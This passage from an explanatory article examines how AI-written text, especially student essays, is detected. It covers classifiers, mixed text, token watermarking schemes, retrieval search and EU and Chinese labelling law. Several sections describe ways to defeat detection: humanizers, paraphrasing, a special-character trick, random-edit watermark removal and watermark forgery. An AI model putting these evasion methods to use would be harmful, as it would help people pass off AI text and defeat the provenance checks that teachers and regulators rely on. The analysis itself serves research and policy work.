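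Detection need not get worse as models improve, partly because capable models can have very recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including two models released after it. According to explanations collected by Desai and colleagues, GPT models hedge and omit the comma before "and" in lists, Claude models put spaces around dashes, and Gemini models pile up adjectives.

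A company could train such habits out of a model. Sadasivan and colleagues considered someone who deliberately trains a model to imitate a particular group's writing. Their argument is stronger in that case than for ordinary chatbots, whose makers mostly have other goals.

### Why detectors need retraining

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) shows how a classifier can fail on a new model even if that model doesn't write like a person. Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. For two GRE questions, Hao had several GPT models write 400 essays each, and trained a separate classifier for each model on perplexity measurements.

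Classifiers trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini recognised essays from the other three, with AUROCs above 0.8, but did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Yet classifiers trained on either of those two models worked fairly well on the other's essays, and a classifier trained on essays from all the models recognised each model's essays very well. So GPT-5's essays were still easy to tell from human ones, but they differed in ways that the classifiers trained on older models hadn't learned. The test included only 100 human essays. It also used the same two questions as the training, so results on ordinary coursework would probably be worse.

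Detectors also fail unevenly on new models. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one classifier did well on DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on GPT-5.2, while another did well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but missed much of the Gemini text. If GPT-5.2's text were too human-like to detect, both classifiers should have failed on it.

Retraining can fix this kind of failure, but the seller has to keep retraining as new models come out, so the age of Turnitin's list of covered models matters. General-purpose models may reduce this work because they can detect AI-generated text with only a prompt. They can also be cheaper. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

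### Mixed text

The tests above mostly used texts written by a person or a model alone. With mixed text, the two distributions can be close even if the model has a very distinctive style. Suppose students run their essays through an AI proofreader that leaves 90% of the essays unchanged. The TV between the proofread essays and the originals is then at most 0.1, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate can flag at most 11% of the proofread essays.

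Heavier editing leaves more traces. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rework 642 published abstracts and gave the results to two commercial detectors:

| AI-edited human abstracts flagged | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–2015 | 64% | 38% |
| Originals from 2023–2025 | 80% | 49% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 2013–2015 originals before editing. The paper calls the edits light, but the prompt was to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes. The table therefore doesn't show how often these detectors would flag a student who used a model only to correct grammar. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram missed less than 3% of them and GPTZero about 15%.

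Rewriting and humanizers can sharply lower detection rates, though *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram has since released a version that catches more humanized text.

Whether the flags on edited abstracts are errors depends on what counts as AI-generated, and researchers disagree about that. In many of the datasets Desai and colleagues used, a human text counts as AI-generated if a model has edited it at all. The lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a threshold. Because of this disagreement, Desai and colleagues didn't score Pangram on edited human texts.

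AI use can be judged by who supplied the ideas as well as by counting words. Schnell compares a writer who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence with one who supplies the argument and has a model draft it. A university might reasonably object to either, or to neither. Desai and colleagues had models classify the source of the ideas separately from the source of the prose. When people had written up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Carbon in 62%.

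Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition of AI text matters. They had 99 people write with and without AI help in an editor that recorded every prompt and change, and kept 362 texts. On average, about half the words in a text came from AI, and the text switched between human and AI writing 23 times. They then scored the same detectors under different definitions, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

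When "AI-generated" meant that at least half of a document came from AI, GPTZero scored 0.91 and Pangram 0.93, compared with 0.74 for flagging every document. Their false positive rates were 12% and 16%, far above their rates on purely human essays. But a "mixed" verdict counted as a flag, so correctly detecting a small amount of AI text in a mostly human document was scored as a false positive.

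Dycke and colleagues also tried a rule closer to many university policies. It allowed AI-generated sentences if the writer had asked the model only to polish the language. F1 fell to about 0.25 for both detectors. GPTZero flagged 54% of the sentences that the rule allowed, and Pangram flagged 60%. Neither detector had access to the prompts, and a polished sentence can look just like one that the model wrote from scratch.

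## Could watermarks do what classifiers cannot?

A classifier judges a text by its style, which can change with every new model. With watermarking, the company that runs the model instead makes it follow a hidden rule when it picks words. A detector that knows the rule checks whether a text follows it more often than chance would explain. The total variation limit still applies, but the company deliberately creates the distance between human and AI text, even if no reader could tell the two apart.

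### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that later researchers often use as a test case. It adds three steps before the model writes each token:

1. A hash function, a fixed recipe for scrambling data, turns the preceding token into a number.
2. That number seeds a random generator, which splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same preceding token always produces the same split.
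3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's scores for the green tokens, and the model then picks a token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks a green one 88% of the time. But if the model is 99% sure that "Obama" comes after "Barack", and "Obama" is on the red list, it will still write "Obama" about 93% of the time, even if every alternative is green. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where several words would fit.

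The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. If $g$ of $T$ tokens are green and the green list is a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, it computes

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The score $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. A text with 140 has a $z$ of about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 100 million times.

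Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, for a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. They detected 98.4% of the 200-token news texts they generated with a small open model. They mainly missed predictable texts, typically ones in which the model reproduced human writing it had memorised.

Turnitin has to estimate its false positive rate from samples of old papers, but a watermark's rate can be calculated directly. The lists are random, so someone who writes in a second language with a small vocabulary is no more likely to pick green words than anyone else. The calculation assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay that repeats the name thirty times would score thirty green tokens from one coincidence, so the detector should count each repeated pair only once.

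### Leaving the average word choice unchanged

Favouring green tokens changes how often the model uses each word, which can make the text worse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a scheme in 2022 that avoids this. The scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign every candidate token a random-looking number $r$ between 0 and 1. The model writes the token with the highest $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Averaged over the random numbers, the model still chooses each token with probability $p$.

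The chosen tokens tend to have high values of $r$, though. If two words are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the higher $r$, and the higher of two random values averages 2/3. The average in unmarked text is 1/2, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with three rounds. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A function that depends on the key gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Each round uses a new function, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and the average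 should be about 0.5 if the text is unmarked. With two candidates per match, this method also leaves the average word choice unchanged. In tests on open models, the watermark was easier to detect than one of Aaronson's type, especially when the model had few plausible words to choose from.

Dathathri and colleagues tested whether users would notice a watermark by randomly sending some queries for Google's Gemini chatbot to a watermarked version and an equal number to an unmarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, neither statistically significant. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side had no significant preference. This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't harm quality. The trial did not measure how often a detector would catch Gemini's text after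 someone edited it.

### Who watermarks text now?

Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini after the trial. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes an early account of OpenAI's plans, which expressed hope of including a watermark in future GPT releases. But in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI was still considering the idea. It said its method was highly accurate and withstood local changes, including paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking the model to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting it.

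OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. Unlike a classifier that flags their own writing, a watermark would correctly reveal that they had help. OpenAI's other concern was scale, since even at 3 false positives per 100,000, checking a billion human-written texts would produce 30,000 false flags.

European law changed the companies' plans in 2026. Anthropic announced that Claude models launched from 2 August would watermark their text worldwide and that older models would follow (Keverenge, 2026, *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*). Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic based its method on SynthID-Text. By October the latest Claude models carried the watermark, according to the title of Hopkins (2026), *The Latest Anthropic Claude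 Models Contain AI Text Watermarks*.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, in which it said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the coming weeks. Developers who use its models through the programming interface can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, doesn't clearly beat the best classifiers at catching unedited AI text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). The best classifiers in the test by Desai and colleagues did at least as well on unedited AI text, with far fewer false positives,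 though on different texts. The watermark's advantages are that its false positive rate depends less on who the writer is, and that its detector needs no retraining when a new model has a different style.

### Short, predictable and edited text

The signal grows with the length of the text. If 70% of the tokens are green, z is 2.8 for 50 tokens, 5.7 for 200 and 8 for 400. Human additions weaken the signal. If a student writes half of a 200-token passage and a model writes the rest with 70% green tokens, z falls from 5.7 to 2.8, below the threshold of 4.

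Predictable text carries little watermark signal, however long it is, because the watermark has few choices to influence. OpenAI reported "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics. Better models may make this worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices. The training that gives chatbots a recognisable style, which helps classifiers, may therefore leave less room for a watermark.

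Rewording removes some of the marked tokens. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing model and ran it on 300-token texts from GPT-2. They used Kirchenbauer's watermark and set every detector to a 1% false positive rate:

| Text | Watermark | DetectGPT | GPTZero (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
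| Unchanged | 100% | 70.3% | 13.9% |
| Light rewording (about 20% of words) | 97.1% | 28.7% | 9.1% |
| Heavy rewording | 68.9% | 8.7% | 7.1% |
| Heavy rewording and reordering | 57.2% | 4.6% | 1.2% |

The watermark survived much better than the other signals. OpenAI's recent result is far worse. According to Rijo, detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. That is surprising given what OpenAI said about paraphrasing in 2024, although textGrain may not be the method it was describing then.

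Part of the explanation may be how many preceding tokens the hidden rule uses. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, a token still counts as evidence if it and the one before it are unchanged. Random changes to a quarter of the tokens leave 56% of these pairs intact. DeepMind's experiments used the four preceding tokens, so five in a row must be unchanged, and only 24% of those sequences are. Using more preceding tokens makes the rule harder for outsiders to work out, but it makes the watermark more fragile.

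### Can a determined user always remove it?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under two assumptions, no watermark can be "strong". A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without seriously damaging the quality of the text. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

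Under these assumptions, an attacker can remove the watermark by changing a few words at random, keeping the new version if it is no worse, and repeating. If a detector rarely flags unmarked text, marked texts can be only a small fraction of all the good answers, so enough of these changes will almost certainly produce an unmarked one. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as good as the one that wrote the text. The meaning doesn't have to stay the same either, because a student only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

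Zhang and colleagues tried this on three watermarks in text from Llama 2. For Kirchenbauer's watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the text's quality only slightly lower.

When a question has only one good answer, small changes can't lead to another, but the model can't watermark its answer either, because it has no other good answers to choose from. The assumption about judging quality also becomes easier to meet as models improve, since people can ask a model to judge. The argument convinces me that watermarks won't withstand a determined attacker.

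Zhang and colleagues point out that a weak watermark can still catch copied and pasted text and make cheating less convenient. Such a watermark could catch many of the students who hand in AI text unchanged, though some would probably start using humanizers once they knew about the watermark.

### Who can check a text?

Turnitin can run its classifier on any essay, but to look for watermarks it would need the key or the detector from every operator whose models students use. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case. Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools when it announced its watermark in August, according to *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026). On 2 December, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Aaronson as "disappointed" that the public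 still had no effective detection tools.

Using more detectors also raises the chance of a false flag. If Turnitin ran ten operators' detectors on every paper, each with an independent 1% false positive rate, about 9.6% of human-written papers would be flagged at least once. If each detector's rate were 3 in 100,000, about 0.03% would be. A combined service would need much stricter thresholds than the one in OpenAI's published tests, so it would miss more AI text.

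Kirchenbauer's scheme works with a public rule, which would let Turnitin check texts without asking anyone. But operators have a reason to keep their detectors private, because a public rule also lets a student edit an essay until the watermark disappears, or somebody forge one by choosing green words. Even with a private key, an attacker may be able to infer enough of the rule from a model's output to forge the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list such attacks among the unsolved problems, so a positive result is not quite proof of where a text came from.

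A genuine watermark doesn't show who supplied the ideas, either. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark also flags text the model has only proofread. A light proofread should leave a weaker signal than a fresh draft, since the model makes few free choices when it copies a sentence. But a watermark can't settle the disputes about mixed text that arise with classifiers.

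Many models have no watermark. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without the watermarking step. Dathathri and colleagues therefore expect classifiers to remain necessary for text from operators and users who don't cooperate.

### Searching stored outputs

An operator could instead keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare a suspicious text with the collection. Krishna and colleagues tested this with a database of 15 million texts, comparing meanings rather than exact words so that rewording wouldn't hide a match. At a 1% false positive rate, the search found 97% of paraphrased passages based on books and 80% of those based on Wikipedia.

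They argue that this method contradicts the impossibility result of Sadasivan and colleagues, because it works however human-like the text is. But that result covers detectors that have only the text to go on. This method also uses a database of what the model wrote, so the result doesn't apply to it.

A popular chatbot would soon fill a much larger database. That database would also hold many answers to the same essay questions, so a student's own essay would be more likely to resemble one of them by chance. The search also creates a privacy problem that a watermark avoids, since the operator has to store its users' interactions and search them on behalf of others. And the search can't find text from a model that somebody runs on their own computer.

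### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, so Claude's marking of proofread text goes further than the Act requires.

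A code of practice explains how to comply. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June and notes that it is voluntary. Anthropic has signed it. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code generally calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is sufficient. The watermark matters more for an essay, because a file's metadata is lost when someone copies the text into another document.

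In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that called existing techniques for marking text promising. Its criteria included how well a mark survives editing, how hard it is to forge, and whether one detection system could cover all providers. Turnitin would need the last of these, but the companies' separate detectors don't yet provide it.

A separate duty requires a clear, visible label on AI text published on matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An essay handed in to a teacher would not normally count as published, so this duty wouldn't require a student to label it.

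China relies more on visible labels. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that generate text to show a notice in the text or the interface around it, and to put a hidden label in the metadata of files. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users may ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The measures forbid people from maliciously removing labels, but a student can delete a notice in seconds and lose the hidden label by copying the text into a new document.
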